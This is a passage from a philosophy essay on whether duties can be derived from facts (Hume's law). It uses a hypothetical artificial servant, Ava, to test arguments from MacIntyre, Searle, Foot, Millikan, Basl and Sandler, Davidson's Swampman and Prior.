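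This inference is valid, but its conclusion is nearly empty, as MacIntyre concedes. A pickpocket also ought to do whatever a pickpocket ought to do, and presumably that means he ought to stop picking pockets. Likewise, Ava ought to do whatever a servant ought to do, but if a servant who was built without being asked has no duty to serve, neither does Ava.

MacIntyre infers that a watch is a bad one from the premises that it keeps time badly and is too heavy to carry comfortably. He infers that a man is a good farmer from his high yields, his programme of soil renewal and the prizes his cows win. He thinks these arguments are valid because "watch" and "farmer" are functional concepts, which we define by the purpose a watch or a farmer characteristically serves. The New York Review of Books review of his book adds that we would not grasp what a watch is unless we already had some idea of its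 function.

These arguments are valid in the same way as "Fritz is a bachelor, so he has no wife". They need a definition as an extra premise, but no moral premise. They count against the most sweeping form of the fact-value distinction, because "this is a bad watch" is both an evaluation and an ordinary fact, but they don't refute Hume's law, because nothing follows about what anyone ought to do. A man who wants something to throw at a noisy cat, for example, has no reason to prefer an accurate watch.

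The fact that a thing is bad of its kind doesn't show what we may do with it. The owner of a bad watch may throw it away, but he may throw away a good one too, because the watch is his and nobody can wrong a watch. Its badness only gives him a motive. Likewise, if Ben may not throw Ava away when she cleans well, her cleaning badly doesn't show that he may.

Some words for roles imply what others owe the person in the role. If Ava is Ben's employee, he owes her wages. But these claims come from the agreement or law that makes her an employee, not from the standard for doing the job well. An employee who has worked badly all week still has a claim to that week's wages.

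MacIntyre claims that "man" was once a functional word too. In the tradition that runs from the Greeks through the Middle Ages, he says, to be a man was to fill a set of roles, such as member of a family, citizen, soldier and servant of God. Moral rules told people how to get from what they happened to be to what they could be if they achieved their proper end. Later philosophers gave up the idea of a proper end, kept most of the rules, and then tried and failed to derive them from human nature as it is. On this account, Hume's law became true of moral arguments when people began to think of a man as an individual before and apart from all his roles, so it is not a timeless truth of logic.

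Suppose the history is right. Slavery was also a role, and a slave who ran away filled it badly, but it doesn't follow that he ought to have stayed. As the reviewer remarks, the end Aristotle describes belongs to free Greek males, not to slaves, women or foreigners. MacIntyre could answer that slavery prevents people from achieving the end all human beings share, so nobody has a duty to be a good slave. This is reasonable, but it means we have to judge a role by whether it is good for the people in it. The neighbour could then no longer argue from Ava's role alone, and would have to show that serving Ben is good for her.

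### Five steps from "is" to "ought"

The American philosopher John Searle tried to derive a duty from facts about what someone said. Searle, in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"* (1964), gives the derivation in five steps:

1. Jones said to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars".
2. Jones promised Smith five dollars.
3. Jones put himself under an obligation to give Smith the money.
4. Jones is under that obligation.
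5. Jones ought to give Smith the money.

Searle adds a premise wherever a step needs one, and claims that none of the added premises is moral. To get from 1 to 2, he adds that anyone who utters these words in certain conditions makes a promise, and that those conditions hold. Jones and Smith must both be conscious and speak English, and Jones must know what he is doing. He must not be joking, acting in a play, drugged or hypnotised. An observer could check all this without holding any moral opinion. The step from 2 to 3 relies on the definition of promising as placing oneself under an obligation. The last two steps rely on what Searle considers tautologies: other things being equal, a person who has placed himself under an obligation is under it, and a person ought to do what he is under an obligation to do.

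The phrase "other things being equal" may hide a moral judgement, since Jones might have promised to do something wicked, or Smith might have released him. Searle replies that someone who has a reason against keeping the promise may have to make a moral judgement about it, but often nobody has such a reason, and then no judgement is needed. If this is wrong, he can move the phrase into the conclusion, because "other things being equal, Jones ought to pay" is still an "ought" statement.

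An obvious objection is that the argument depends on the moral principle that people ought to keep their promises. Searle thinks this principle is as empty as "triangles have three sides". He says people miss this because they confuse two questions. The first, asked from outside the practice of promising, is whether we ought to have it at all. The second is whether, given the practice, a person ought to keep his promises, and anyone who understands what a promise is already knows that he ought to.

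Many philosophers tried to refute Searle's derivation. Jaggar (1974) notes that he apparently found none of their attempts convincing, since he published a revised version of it as the last chapter of *Speech Acts*. Aydemir's *The Ups and Downs of Searle's Deriving "Ought" from "Is"* (2025) continues the debate.

Hare made the best reply to Searle in *The Promising Game* (1964; Polish translation *Gra w obiecywanie*, 1984). He combines two of Searle's added premises into the rule that, in the right conditions, anyone who says "I promise" places himself under an obligation. He then asks whether this rule is true by definition, and compares it with a rule of baseball. "In baseball, a batter must leave the field if a fielder catches his hit before it lands" is true by definition, because the rules define the game. Without the words "in baseball", it becomes an instruction to players, and a definition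 cannot make anyone leave a field. Similarly, "whoever says these words is obliged" is true by definition only if we add "in the practice of promising".

Hare also imagines a society in which people have obligations, such as feeding their children, but can't take on new ones just by speaking. Someone proposes that they should be able to do so by saying "I hereby undertake an obligation", and the others are puzzled about how words could do this. To make the phrase work, he has to get them to accept that people ought to do what they have said they undertake to do. Hare says this is a new moral principle, and more than a new way of talking, because people who accept it will have to do things they didn't have to do before. In the same way, "I claim this land" gave a settler in pioneer America a right to the land only because people accepted a principle about such claims.

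According to Hare, Searle's derivation uses "promise" in two senses. If promising is only saying certain words in certain conditions, Jones promised, but we need a moral principle to infer that he is under an obligation. If promising also includes coming under an obligation, the inference is trivial, but we can't tell from the words and conditions alone that he promised.

Searle considers a related objection, that an anthropologist could go through all five steps and mean only that Jones did what these people call promising, and that according to them he ought to pay. Searle replies that a parallel argument about what people believe doesn't make his own invalid. This is true, but it doesn't answer Hare's point. The anthropologist accepts every fact about Jones's words and the local practice, and he makes no mistake about those facts if he declines to conclude that Jones ought to pay.

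We can imagine a city where anyone who touches a captive and says "I hereby enslave you" places the captive under an obligation to obey him. "Enslave" is the citizens' word for this act, just as "promise" is ours for what Jones did. We can copy Searle's five steps and conclude that the captive ought to obey, but this is false. Searle could say that enslaving someone creates an obligation only under the city's rules. But then we need a reason to think that promising creates more than an obligation under the rules of promising. There are good moral reasons to think so, but Searle's premises don't include them. People benefit from being able to rely on one another, and Jones chose to give Smith his word, whereas the captive didn't choose to be enslaved.

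Searle's derivation succeeds if "ought" means only "is required by the rules of the practice", but then it proves less than it seemed to. *The Varieties of Normativity*, an essay on social ontology, describes the "ought" he derives as humble and dramatically different from the one that has always preoccupied moral philosophers. In the stronger sense of "ought", the derivation relies on an unstated premise, though almost everybody accepts it.

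### Whether design could bind as a promise does

The neighbour's premise 2a, that a being built to serve has no right to refuse, is much less popular, so he might hope to copy Searle's argument. He would say that Ben wrote "I hereby make Ava to serve me" in his notebook, and so made Ava to serve him. He would then infer that Ben placed her under an obligation to serve, that she is therefore under one, and that she therefore ought to serve.

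The third step fails even if Searle's whole argument is right. A promise places the speaker himself under an obligation, and Searle can plausibly treat this as part of what "promise" means. But the meaning of "make" does not imply that making someone for a purpose places her under an obligation. A person can understand every word and still say that Ben made Ava to serve him and that she has no obligation to do so.

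The neighbour can reply that people often acquire duties without agreeing to them. A captain's order gives a midshipman a duty, and a parliament can tax people who voted against the tax. But these powers need a justification. If someone asks why the midshipman has to obey, we can say that he enlisted, or that a ship is unsafe when nobody is in charge. "Because Ben wrote it in his notebook" is not a justification of this kind. The neighbour could propose a new practice in which makers have such a power, and everyone except Ava might accept it. Ava would then have a duty under its rules, just as the captive does in the city.

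Making Ava promise would not help Ben much. Suppose he builds her to say "I hereby promise to serve you" when he first switches her on. If she merely plays back the words, she hasn't promised, since Searle requires that the speaker know what she is doing and not be under hypnosis. The case is harder if she understands the words and sincerely wants to say them, but only because Ben designed her to want to. A man who promises because of an upbringing he did not choose is still bound, but his parents usually didn't raise him in order to obtain that very promise for themselves. If Ava's promise does bind her, it is because she made it, so a second Ava with the same design who stayed silent would have no such duty.

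Promises also create claims, which standards of good service can't do. When Jones promises Smith five dollars, Smith acquires a claim to the money, which he can insist on or give up. If Ben promises Ava Sundays off, she has a claim to them however badly she cleans during the week.

### Natural goodness

In *Natural Goodness* (2001), Philippa Foot looks for standards that depend neither on us, as a watch's do, nor on a practice, as the force of a promise does. She follows Geach in taking "good" to be attributive. Rind's *What Is an Attributive Adjective?* lists this passage among several later uses of the term. Foot then applies the idea to living things. An oak needs deep roots, so one with shallow roots is defective, whether or not anybody wants a tree.

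Foot takes the logic of these judgements from the American philosopher Michael Thompson, who had published his account in 1995 and developed it in *Life and Action* (2008). Thompson studies statements about a form of life, such as "the domestic cat has four legs". This does not mean that all cats have four legs, since some have lost one. It need not even mean that most do. "The mayfly breeds shortly before it dies" is true, although most mayflies die before they can breed. Such statements describe how a kind of creature lives, and together with a fact about an individual they yield a judgement about it:

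1. Cats have four legs.
2. Tibbles is a cat and has three legs.
3. Therefore, Tibbles is defective in that respect.

Foot adds that lacking a typical feature is a defect only if the feature helps creatures of that kind to do what they characteristically do, such as feeding, defending themselves and reproducing. The blue tit has a blue patch on its head, but she thinks that a blue tit without one may have nothing wrong with it, if the patch plays no part in its life. A peacock with a drab tail is defective, because a peahen chooses her mate partly by his tail. This test concerns how the creatures live now, so it differs from an etiological function, which depends on why a feature exists.

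Foot thinks we judge human character in the same way. Wolves hunt in packs, and a wolf that eats with the pack but never joins the hunt is defective. Human beings also depend on one another, and they need a way to rely on what others will do when nobody can force them. A man who breaks his promises therefore has a defect in his will, which Foot considers as much a fact about him as bad eyesight.

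She illustrates this with the nineteenth-century explorer Maklay, whose servant in the Malay archipelago took the job on condition that Maklay never photograph him. One day, while the servant was asleep, Maklay badly wanted to take his picture. The servant would never have known, but Maklay kept his word.

In Foot's case, Maklay owed his servant something because of their agreement. Foot judges Maklay by the standard for a good human being, and the standard for a good servant plays no part. In general, if Ava has a claim against Ben, Ben has the duty, so we should ask what a good person in Ben's position would do. Even a complete account of what makes Ava good of her kind would not answer that question.

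Among animals, too, doing what a good member of its kind does gives a creature no claim against others. A cuckoo lays her egg in a warbler's nest, and when the chick hatches, it pushes the warbler's eggs out. A chick too weak to do this would be a defective cuckoo and would probably go hungry. Foot can accept this, since on her view we judge each creature by what its own kind needs. But nobody infers that the warbler owes the cuckoo a nest, or that a birdwatcher would wrong the chick by putting the eggs back.

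Applying the test to human beings is more troubling. Suppose that for most of human history, groups of men raided their neighbours, and the raiders' children ate better as a result. Then "human beings raid their neighbours" looks as well founded as "wolves hunt in packs", and a man who stays at home seems to have a defect.

Foot replies that human good does not consist in survival and reproduction, and that a person who chooses to remain childless need not be defective. Human beings can ask whether they have good reason to do what their ancestors did, and this ability is part of how they live. Thompson adds that we know our own form of life partly by living it, so we don't have to rely on a naturalist's observations.

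These answers make the view more attractive, but they weaken it as a derivation of values from facts. If we describe human life only as a naturalist would, it is hard to see why we should include promising and leave out raiding. If we leave out raiding because people have good reason not to do it, we have used a judgement about reasons to decide what belongs in the description. Foot might not mind this, since she thinks judgements about reasons are judgements about how human beings live well. But then a person with no moral views could not accept her premises, so her argument doesn't refute Hume's law.

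None of this helps the neighbour much. He might say that Ava belongs to a new kind whose characteristic activity is serving, so an Ava who refuses is like a wolf that won't hunt. But a wolf's hunting feeds wolves, while Ava's cleaning benefits Ben. Foot distinguishes natural goodness from the usefulness of plants and animals to people, and cleaning Ben's kitchen looks like mere usefulness. Ben could make cleaning serve the Avas' own needs by arranging for them to have to clean in order to recharge. Refusing might then be a defect, but a defect does not take away rights, just as a man born blind has the same claim as anyone else not to be locked in a cellar.

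### Rights with and without a premise about nature

Foot does not offer a theory of rights, but two defenders of natural law, the view that some moral principles hold for human beings whatever their governments decide, argued about how rights relate to human nature. They agreed that people have natural rights and disagreed about whether to accept Hume's law.

John Finnis accepts that values cannot be inferred from facts alone. In *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980), he denies that the best natural lawyers, including Thomas Aquinas, ever tried to deduce duties from facts about human nature. He starts from goods that he thinks anyone can see are worth pursuing: life, knowledge, play, the experience of beauty, friendship, practical reasonableness and religion. He thinks people grasp that knowledge is good by reflecting on what it is like to want to know something and find it out, not by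 inferring it from the fact that people are curious. He adds that a sceptic who argues that knowledge is worthless seems to assume that this conclusion is worth knowing. From these goods, and from requirements of reasonable choice such as not picking favourites arbitrarily and never acting directly against a basic good, he derives duties towards other people and therefore rights, including the right not to be killed as a means to someone else's end.

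His argument has values among its premises, so it doesn't challenge Hume's law. His critics have to dispute his list of goods or his requirements. For instance, a critic can grant that friendship is good and still doubt that acting against one basic good to save another is always wrong.

Henry Veatch, an American Aristotelian, thought that Finnis had conceded too much. He argued that if the goods have no basis in human nature, it is unclear why they are good for human beings. An acorn tends by nature to become an oak, and its full growth is its good. Human beings likewise have a nature directed towards a certain kind of life, and Veatch held that it is a fact about them that this life is their good. He denied that nature consists of facts to which we have to add values. In *Human Rights: Fact or Fancy?* (1985), he derives rights from this account. Each person ought to become what human nature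 fits him to be, so other people ought not to stop him.

Finnis replies that the goods do depend on human nature, since beings with a different nature would have different goods. He denies only that we learn what the goods are by first studying human nature and then deducing them from it. This seems a fair reply, because one fact can depend on another without being deducible from it by logic alone, as the fact that a glass contains water depends on the fact that it contains H2O.

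Veatch's argument for rights has two steps that need support. First, an acorn grows into an oak, but it doesn't follow that it ought to in the way a person ought to fulfil a duty. Second, even if Jones ought to perfect himself, it doesn't follow without a further premise that Smith owes it to Jones to leave him alone. Two runners in a race, for example, each ought to try to win, but neither has to let the other win.

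The two views also lead to different results for Ava. If she can think, enjoy a game and make a friend, Finnis's goods seem open to her, whatever Ben built her for. On Veatch's view, her rights depend on her nature. Aristotelians usually say that an artefact has no nature of its own, only a purpose that its maker gave it. If so, Veatch's argument gives her no rights, although she thinks and feels pain. If her nature is instead to serve, she has a right to serve without interference and a claim to whatever keeps her in working order. This would be a claim of a sort, but the reasons for honouring it would be the same as an owner's reasons for keeping a toaster clean. Veatch could avoid both results by saying that a being who can think has a rational nature, however she came to exist. This seems his best reply, and it makes Ben's purpose irrelevant.

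### Words that describe and evaluate at once

The neighbour might object that all these criticisms assume we can separate facts from values. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam argues in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002) that often we can't, because a single word may both describe and evaluate. His main example is "cruel". A parent who calls a teacher very cruel has criticised him, and doesn't need to add that he is not a good teacher. But a historian can also write that a king was cruel, or that a regime's cruelties led to a rebellion, to describe and explain what happened.

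People who want to keep facts and values apart usually try to divide words like "cruel" into a description, something like "causes great suffering", and an expression of disapproval. Putnam replies that this description doesn't pick out the same acts as "cruel". Before anaesthetics, surgeons caused terrible pain without being cruel. And someone can be cruel to a young person by leading him into a wasted life, even if the victim feels no pain and never knows what he has missed. To work out which acts are cruel, we have to understand what is wrong with cruelty.

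If Putnam is right, statements don't divide neatly into factual and evaluative ones, which is a serious problem for the fact-value distinction as a claim that the two differ in kind. He allows that people may still distinguish facts from values for particular purposes. This doesn't refute Hume's law, because someone who infers that Ben did something bad from "Ben was cruel to Ava" starts with a premise that is already partly evaluative.

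A defender of the distinction can also replace "causes great suffering" with a better description, perhaps "causes serious harm out of indifference or for pleasure". Putnam would look for another mismatch, but he doesn't need to find one every time to cast doubt on whether the division can always be made.

Unlike "cruel", "servant" can be used without evaluating anyone. A census clerk can record that a house contains two servants without praising or criticising anyone, and without implying that the servants may not leave. So "Ava is a servant" can state a fact about her without giving her the reason to obey that the neighbour is looking for. If he defines "servant" as someone with a duty to serve, Ben's notebooks show only that Ben wanted a servant, not that Ava is one. Aristotle's use of "slave by nature" has the same problem.

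"Designed for" is even less promising. An iron boot in a museum may have been designed for crushing a prisoner's foot. This purpose gives us a standard, since one boot may crush feet more efficiently than another. But knowing the purpose doesn't give us any reason to use the boot, let alone show that it would be wrong to refuse.

Some words for what happens between masters and servants, such as "exploit", "abandon" and "betray", do fit Putnam's description. By saying that Ben exploits Ava, her defender both describes how he treats her and accuses him of taking something he has no right to take. Like "cruel", these words apply to Ben's conduct. To find out whether he exploits Ava, we would have to know what she gets in return for her work, whether she can leave, and what he does to her when she says no. We could not learn any of this from the notebooks he kept before he built her.

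## Functions defined by history, 1973–2019

Foot judged a creature by how its kind lives now, but other philosophers look to the past. They say that a heart that cannot pump has failed to do what it is supposed to do, and that hearts are supposed to pump because of how they came to exist. That looks like a norm drawn from origin alone, which is what the neighbour wants for Ava.

### A heart that cannot pump

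A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. The noise can be useful to a doctor with a stethoscope, but only pumping is the heart's function. The American philosopher Larry Wright explained the difference in his article "Functions" (1973). On his analysis, the function of X is Z if and only if X is there because it does Z and Z is a result of X's being there. Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, not because they make a noise. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits Wright's article with redirecting the whole debate.

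Christopher Boorse soon found a counterexample. A scientist builds a laser and connects it by a rubber hose to a supply of chlorine. The hose breaks, and the gas knocks him out before he can mend the hose. The break remains because it releases gas, so on Wright's analysis releasing gas is its function, which seems absurd.

One way to avoid this result is to require a history of copying. Nobody copied the break from earlier breaks that released gas. Ruth Millikan, another American philosopher, built a theory of this kind in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, restates it roughly. A thing has F as a "proper function" if it meets either of these conditions:

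- It is a copy of earlier things that did F, partly because of features it shares with them, and it exists because they did F.
- It is the product of something that itself had the function of doing F, and that normally does F by producing things like this one.

Hearts meet the condition about copying, because animals inherit them from ancestors that survived thanks to their hearts' pumping. Ava meets the condition about products. Millikan thinks that a person's intentions also have functions, and Ben's intention to have a clean house has the function of getting it clean. The intention works by leading him to build Ava, so cleaning is a function of hers, even if she is the first of her kind.

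Philosophers usually group Wright and Millikan together, but Wright denied that "because it does Z" means "because things like it did Z in the past". Millikan therefore says their analyses do not overlap at all.

Millikan's appeal to the past lets her explain malfunction. On Robert Cummins's rival theory, a part's function is whatever it contributes to some ability of a larger system. Clouds would then have the function of making rain in the water cycle, but a cloud that makes no rain has not malfunctioned. A heart that cannot pump doesn't have the function of pumping on his theory. On Millikan's theory it does, because its function depends on what ancestral hearts did. Attracting a mate can likewise be the function of mating displays even if most of them fail, so a function is not just whatever things of a kind usually do.

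We can now state the argument that seems to draw a norm from an origin:

1. This heart is a copy of earlier hearts.
2. It exists because they pumped blood.
3. It cannot pump blood.
4. Therefore, it is malfunctioning.

The premises are biological, and adding Millikan's account of functions makes the argument valid without a moral premise. Some critics object that William Harvey discovered what the heart is for in the seventeenth century, before anyone had heard of natural selection. Millikan replies that she is saying what functions turn out to be, as chemists did when they said that water is H2O, rather than analysing what people mean by "function".

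However, step 4 implies nothing about what someone ought to do, may do or has a right to, which is what Hume's law concerns. In a later essay, *Biofunctions*, Millikan explains that she took "proper" from the Latin for "one's own" and did not mean it as praise. She calls functions normative, but by "norm" she means any measure from which things can depart, such as an average or the regularity behind "it ought to be sunny tomorrow".

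### From function to moral status

Some environmental philosophers hope to get further. Paul Taylor, in *Respect for Nature* (1986), described every living organism as a goal-directed centre of life that pursues its own good in its own way. Gary Varner, in *In Nature's Interests?* (1998), based an organism's biological interests on the functions that natural selection gave its parts. Moosavi, in *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*, examines this line of thought. For a maple tree, it goes like this:

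1. Maples have roots because the roots of earlier maples absorbed water.
2. Therefore, absorbing water is a function of a maple's roots.
3. Whatever helps an organism's parts to perform their functions is good for it, and whatever prevents them is bad for it.
4. Therefore, rain is good for a maple and drought is bad for it, so it has a good of its own.
5. Whatever has a good of its own has interests.
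6. Whatever has interests has moral status.
7. Therefore, a maple has moral status.

Step 1 is descriptive, and step 2 follows from it under Millikan's theory. Step 5 can be a definition, since Moosavi uses "has interests" to mean only that things can be good or bad for the organism. Taylor preferred to say that an organism has "a good of its own", because organisms such as maples don't take an interest in anything, even the rain they need.

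Step 6 is a bridge premise, and plainly a moral one. Taylor knew he needed something like it. He held that a person can admit a plant has a good and still ask whether anyone ought to care about it, so he argued separately that living things have what he called inherent worth. Even then, he did not claim that plants have moral rights in the traditional sense.

Step 3 is harder to classify. If "good for it" only means "helps its parts to perform their functions", step 3 is a definition and the argument remains descriptive as far as step 5. But friendship is good for Ben in a richer sense, because anyone who cares about him has a reason to want it for him. In that sense step 3 could be false. A Pacific salmon stops eating, swims upstream, spawns and dies. Natural selection favoured this behaviour because it led salmon to leave more young. By step 3, whatever helps the salmon's body to carry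 out this behaviour is good for the salmon, even though the behaviour will soon kill the salmon.

The argument is persuasive only if "good for" means the same thing throughout. A reader could accept step 3 in the thin sense, where it is easiest to defend, and step 6 in the rich sense, where it is most attractive, without accepting the argument.

Peter Singer and others reject it at step 4. They hold that a being has interests only if it can suffer or enjoy things. On this view, gardeners who talk about what is good for a tree are speaking metaphorically or thinking of their own plans for it.

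### Whether wheelbarrows have a good of their own

A maple has roots because of what roots do, and a wheelbarrow has handles because someone chose them for what they do. Basl and Sandler (2013), in *The good of non-sentient entities*, argue that if this kind of history gives the maple a good of its own, it gives the wheelbarrow one too. They look for differences between organisms and artefacts that would block this conclusion, and reject each one.

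The maple is alive, but anyone who appeals to this has to explain why life matters here, or they have only repeated that organisms have a good and artefacts don't. Organisms respond to changes and repair themselves, but a computer also speeds up its fan when it gets hot and isolates infected files. Organisms also have a natural origin. To test whether this matters, Basl and Sandler imagine an organism with only the genes it needs to survive, repair itself and reproduce. Taking away its nutrients seems bad for it, whether it evolved or was made in a laboratory.

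Basl and Sandler argue that a wheelbarrow's purpose can be its own even though it comes from the designer, because explaining how something got a goal doesn't settle whose goal it is. They imagine parents who use genes and upbringing to make their daughter want to be a musician. The ambition is still hers, even though their plan explains it. It also doesn't matter that people make artefacts to use them. People bred some dogs to catch rats, and breaking such a dog's leg is still bad for the dog.

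These replies support the case that Ava has a good of her own. If Ben designed her to love painting, she is still the one who loves it, and being built for use does not prevent her from having a good of her own. The replies offer less support for the wheelbarrow's case, because the daughter and the dog have minds. Basl and Sandler also mention that alkaline soil is still bad for blueberry bushes that people have bred for better fruit. A bush has no mind, but its wild ancestors already grew badly in such soil. None of these examples shows that a designer's purpose can give a good to a thing that would otherwise have none.

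Still, Basl and Sandler accept that artefacts have a good. They suggest that if humans died out, rust would be bad for the cars left behind. This sounds reasonable in the thin sense, since rust stops a car from working. Moosavi similarly remarks that when people say washing a kitchen knife by hand is good for it, they usually mean that it is good for how the knife works.

Varner tried to exclude artefacts from the things that have interests by counting only functions that come from natural selection. Moosavi objects that Varner never explains why the kind of selection should matter. The criterion may also include too much, because some simple replicating crystals in clay can meet the conditions for natural selection, and nobody thinks crystals have interests.

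If artefacts do have a good of their own, anyone who keeps step 6 has to grant them moral status, and so has to say that scrapping a car needs a justification for the car's own sake. In *The Death of the Ethic of Life* (2019), Basl treats this as a reason to abandon the view that every living thing matters morally, since the same view would make everything from can openers to computers matter. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews presents his case as a dilemma. Basl thinks only the historical account of functions can explain how a mindless organism has a good at all, but anyone who uses that account to defend the moral status of maples also has to grant it to many things that nobody wants to give it to.

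The alternative is to reject step 6 and say that a good of this kind does not confer moral status. Basl and Sandler allow this, because they deny that having a good settles how anyone should respond to it. This is the better response because it explains why nobody owes a can opener anything, without denying that rust is bad for cars. But it applies to maples too, so anyone who thinks maples matter for their own sake needs a reason other than the history of their roots.

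### Organisms that someone designed

Biologists have begun to make things that are both organisms and artefacts. In 2006 a team reported that it had engineered yeast to produce a precursor of the malaria drug artemisinin. In 2010 another team synthesised a genome and put it into a bacterial cell, which then lived using that genome.

Holm's *Biological Interests, Normative Functions, and Synthetic Biology* (2012) uses a more extreme case against Varner. An artificial organism called Arto can sustain itself and reproduce, but does nothing else. It seems to be in Arto's interest for its membrane to keep filtering what enters. But Arto has no history of natural selection, so Varner has to say that it has no biological interests. A later paper, *Organism and Artifact?*, calls such beings "Paley organisms", presumably after William Paley, the English theologian who compared living things to watches.

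Holm prefers an organisational theory of function, like that of Mossio and colleagues (2009), on which a part's function is its contribution to a system that in turn maintains the part. Arto's membrane protects the rest of Arto, and the rest of Arto rebuilds the membrane. Who or what first assembled Arto makes no difference to the membrane's function. Holm claims that this theory covers both evolved and artificial organisms, and that it gives organisms interests in a sense in which artefacts have none. A wheelbarrow's handles do not keep it in existence, and it does not maintain them. He also claims that on his theory a part's function can never conflict with the organism's interests, as it seems to in the salmon.

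But the theory may include too much. A candle flame melts the wax that feeds it, so it helps maintain itself, and Holm concedes that he might have to grant interests to flames and hurricanes.

In *Nothing Good Will Come from Giving up on Aetiological Accounts of Teleology*, Basl replies that Arto is no reason to stop defining functions by history. Arto's designer chose the membrane because it filters, and this was selection, though not natural selection. On this view, Arto has interests that come from its design.

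Biologists can give a microbe a "kill switch", a set of genes that destroys it if it escapes from the laboratory. The designer chose these genes because they kill, so killing the microbe is their function. By step 3, whatever helps the switch to work is good for the microbe, even though the switch kills it. Basl could answer that the switch serves one of the microbe's ends and frustrates the others. But then "good for" means only success at the ends the designer chose, and it is hard to see why that should matter to anyone who doesn't share them.

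The same goes for Ava. Suppose Ben installs a switch that destroys her mind the first time she disobeys him. If the switch destroys her mind, it has worked as designed, but this isn't good for her. So the neighbour can't argue that serving Ben must be good for Ava just because Ben designed her to serve.

### Swampman

In "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987), Donald Davidson, another American philosopher, imagined a being with no designer and no ancestors. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks home, greets Davidson's friends and starts writing philosophy, and nobody notices any difference.

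Davidson, who was interested in thought and meaning, held that Swampman does not really recognise the friends, because he has never met them. The case is also a problem for historical theories of function. Millikan considers a similar accidental double, which she writes "falls under no norms". She says that the thing in its chest does not have the function of circulating blood, which means that it would not have malfunctioned if it stopped.

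Millikan compares this to fool's gold, which has enough of the marks of gold to deceive people. Basl says that if he threw some gears over his shoulder and they happened to fall into the shape of a clock, they would not be for telling the time. Basl and Sandler also accept that a flower that came about by chance would have no good of its own, even if it were identical to one that has.

Someone might conclude that Swampman has no rights:

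1. A being has interests only if its parts have functions.
2. Swampman's parts have no functions.
3. A being without interests has no rights.
4. Therefore, Swampman has no rights.

Step 1 is the weak point. Basl observes that an instant dog with a mind would have the same psychological interests as any other dog, so torturing it would still be bad. If Swampman feels pain, he has an interest in avoiding it, whether or not his heart has a function.

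Some philosophers, including Fred Dretske, think that a brain state represents something only because of its history. If they are right, Swampman may have no beliefs or desires when he first appears. He might still feel pain, since pain might depend only on how his brain works now. If a theory implied that Swampman feels nothing when he screams and pulls his hand from the fire, we would have more reason to doubt the theory than to refuse to help him.

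Swampman lacks some rights because he has no past. He has no claim to Davidson's salary, or to the lift a friend promised Davidson. Like Ben's right to the bicycle he bought, these rights depend on past events, but a claim not to be burned doesn't seem to.

Suppose the lightning produces an exact copy of Ava, with no maker and no purpose. If Ben found the copy in the swamp and told her to clean his kitchen, she would surely be free to refuse. The neighbour has to say that Ava may not refuse, although she and the copy differ only in their pasts. Supervenience allows this, but he can no longer justify the difference by anything about Ava as she is now. His case depends entirely on 2a, his premise that a being built to serve has no right to refuse.

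### Standards and reasons

Paul Sheldon Davies, in *Norms of Nature* (2001), denied that natural selection creates norms of any kind, even for hearts. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection favoured hearts because they could pump.
2. Therefore, the kind of thing that has pumping as its selected function includes only things that can pump.
3. A heart that cannot pump does not belong to this kind.
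4. Therefore, it does not have the function of pumping, and cannot fail to perform it.

Davies thought that we see a failure because we expect hearts to pump, and that we then mistake our expectation for something in nature.

Step 2 is doubtful. Natural selection favoured hearts that pumped, but we can group their descendants by ancestry instead of by what each can do. Millikan groups words this way, so a child who pronounces "sin" like "thin" has mispronounced "sin" rather than correctly pronounced "thin". A diseased heart is likewise a heart because of what it descends from, so it can fail at what hearts were selected to do.

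Even so, Davies was right to be suspicious. The history of hearts gives us a standard for judging whether a heart works, but it does not give anyone a reason to act. Some tapeworms have hooks that grip the wall of the gut. If the hooks break, they malfunction by the same test as a diseased heart, but no doctor has a reason to mend them. A doctor mends a heart because the patient wants to live, and she would have the same reason if the patient were Swampman.

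Millikan's theory doesn't imply that people may never stop an organ from performing its function, and sometimes they have good reason to do so. A woman who takes the contraceptive pill, for example, usually prevents her ovaries from releasing eggs. A critic who says she should not, because releasing eggs is what ovaries are for, needs a bridge premise, perhaps that nobody may prevent an organ from doing what it is for. That premise seems false, since a surgeon may stop a healthy heart during an operation.

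We can therefore grant the neighbour all of Millikan's theory. Cleaning is one of Ava's functions, and she fails to perform it when she refuses to clean. He may even call her refusal a malfunction. But that doesn't show that she has neglected a duty, because a can opener that won't open cans also malfunctions without neglecting one.

Ava's history provides another standard besides her function. Millikan holds that an intention's function is to bring about what the person intends. If Ava intends to spend the afternoon reading, her intention has the function of getting her to read, and it fails if Ben drags her back to the kitchen. Ava should be cleaning by one standard and reading by the other, and neither standard determines which she should follow.

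## Proofs of Hume's law, 1960–2025

So far, every attempt to infer a duty for Ava from Ben's notebooks has needed a moral premise. Defenders of Hume's law think logicians can prove that any attempt without one will fail. But the simplest form of the law is false, so they first had to work out which version to prove.

### Tea-drinkers and New Zealanders

In its simplest form, the law divides all statements into moral and non-moral ones, and holds that no valid argument leads from non-moral premises to a moral conclusion. Arthur Prior, a logician from New Zealand, defended it in a book of 1949 and then changed his mind. Prior (1960), in *The autonomy of ethics*, attacked the law with examples like this one:

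1. Tea-drinking is common in England.
2. Therefore, either all New Zealanders ought to be shot or tea-drinking is common in England.

This is valid, because an either-or statement is true whenever one of its halves is. The next argument is valid too, because its premises rule out one half and leave the other:

1. Tea-drinking is not common in England.
2. Either all New Zealanders ought to be shot or tea-drinking is common in England.
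3. Therefore, all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

The simple law is false whether the either-or statement is moral or non-moral. If the statement is moral, the argument that ends with it goes from a non-moral premise to a moral conclusion. If it is non-moral, the argument that New Zealanders ought to be shot reaches a moral conclusion from only non-moral premises.

Relevance logicians, who require the premises of a valid argument to bear on its conclusion, usually reject the inference about shooting New Zealanders. This does not save the simple law, because Humberstone's *A Farewell to Fragility* (2024) gives a version of Prior's argument without that inference. Suppose that the either-or statement is non-moral, and that the negation of a non-moral statement is always non-moral. Then the negation of the either-or statement, "tea-drinking is not common in England, and it is not the case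 that all New Zealanders ought to be shot", is non-moral. It entails "it is not the case that all New Zealanders ought to be shot", which a defender of the law must therefore also call non-moral. The negation of that statement, that they all ought to be shot, is then non-moral too, which is absurd.

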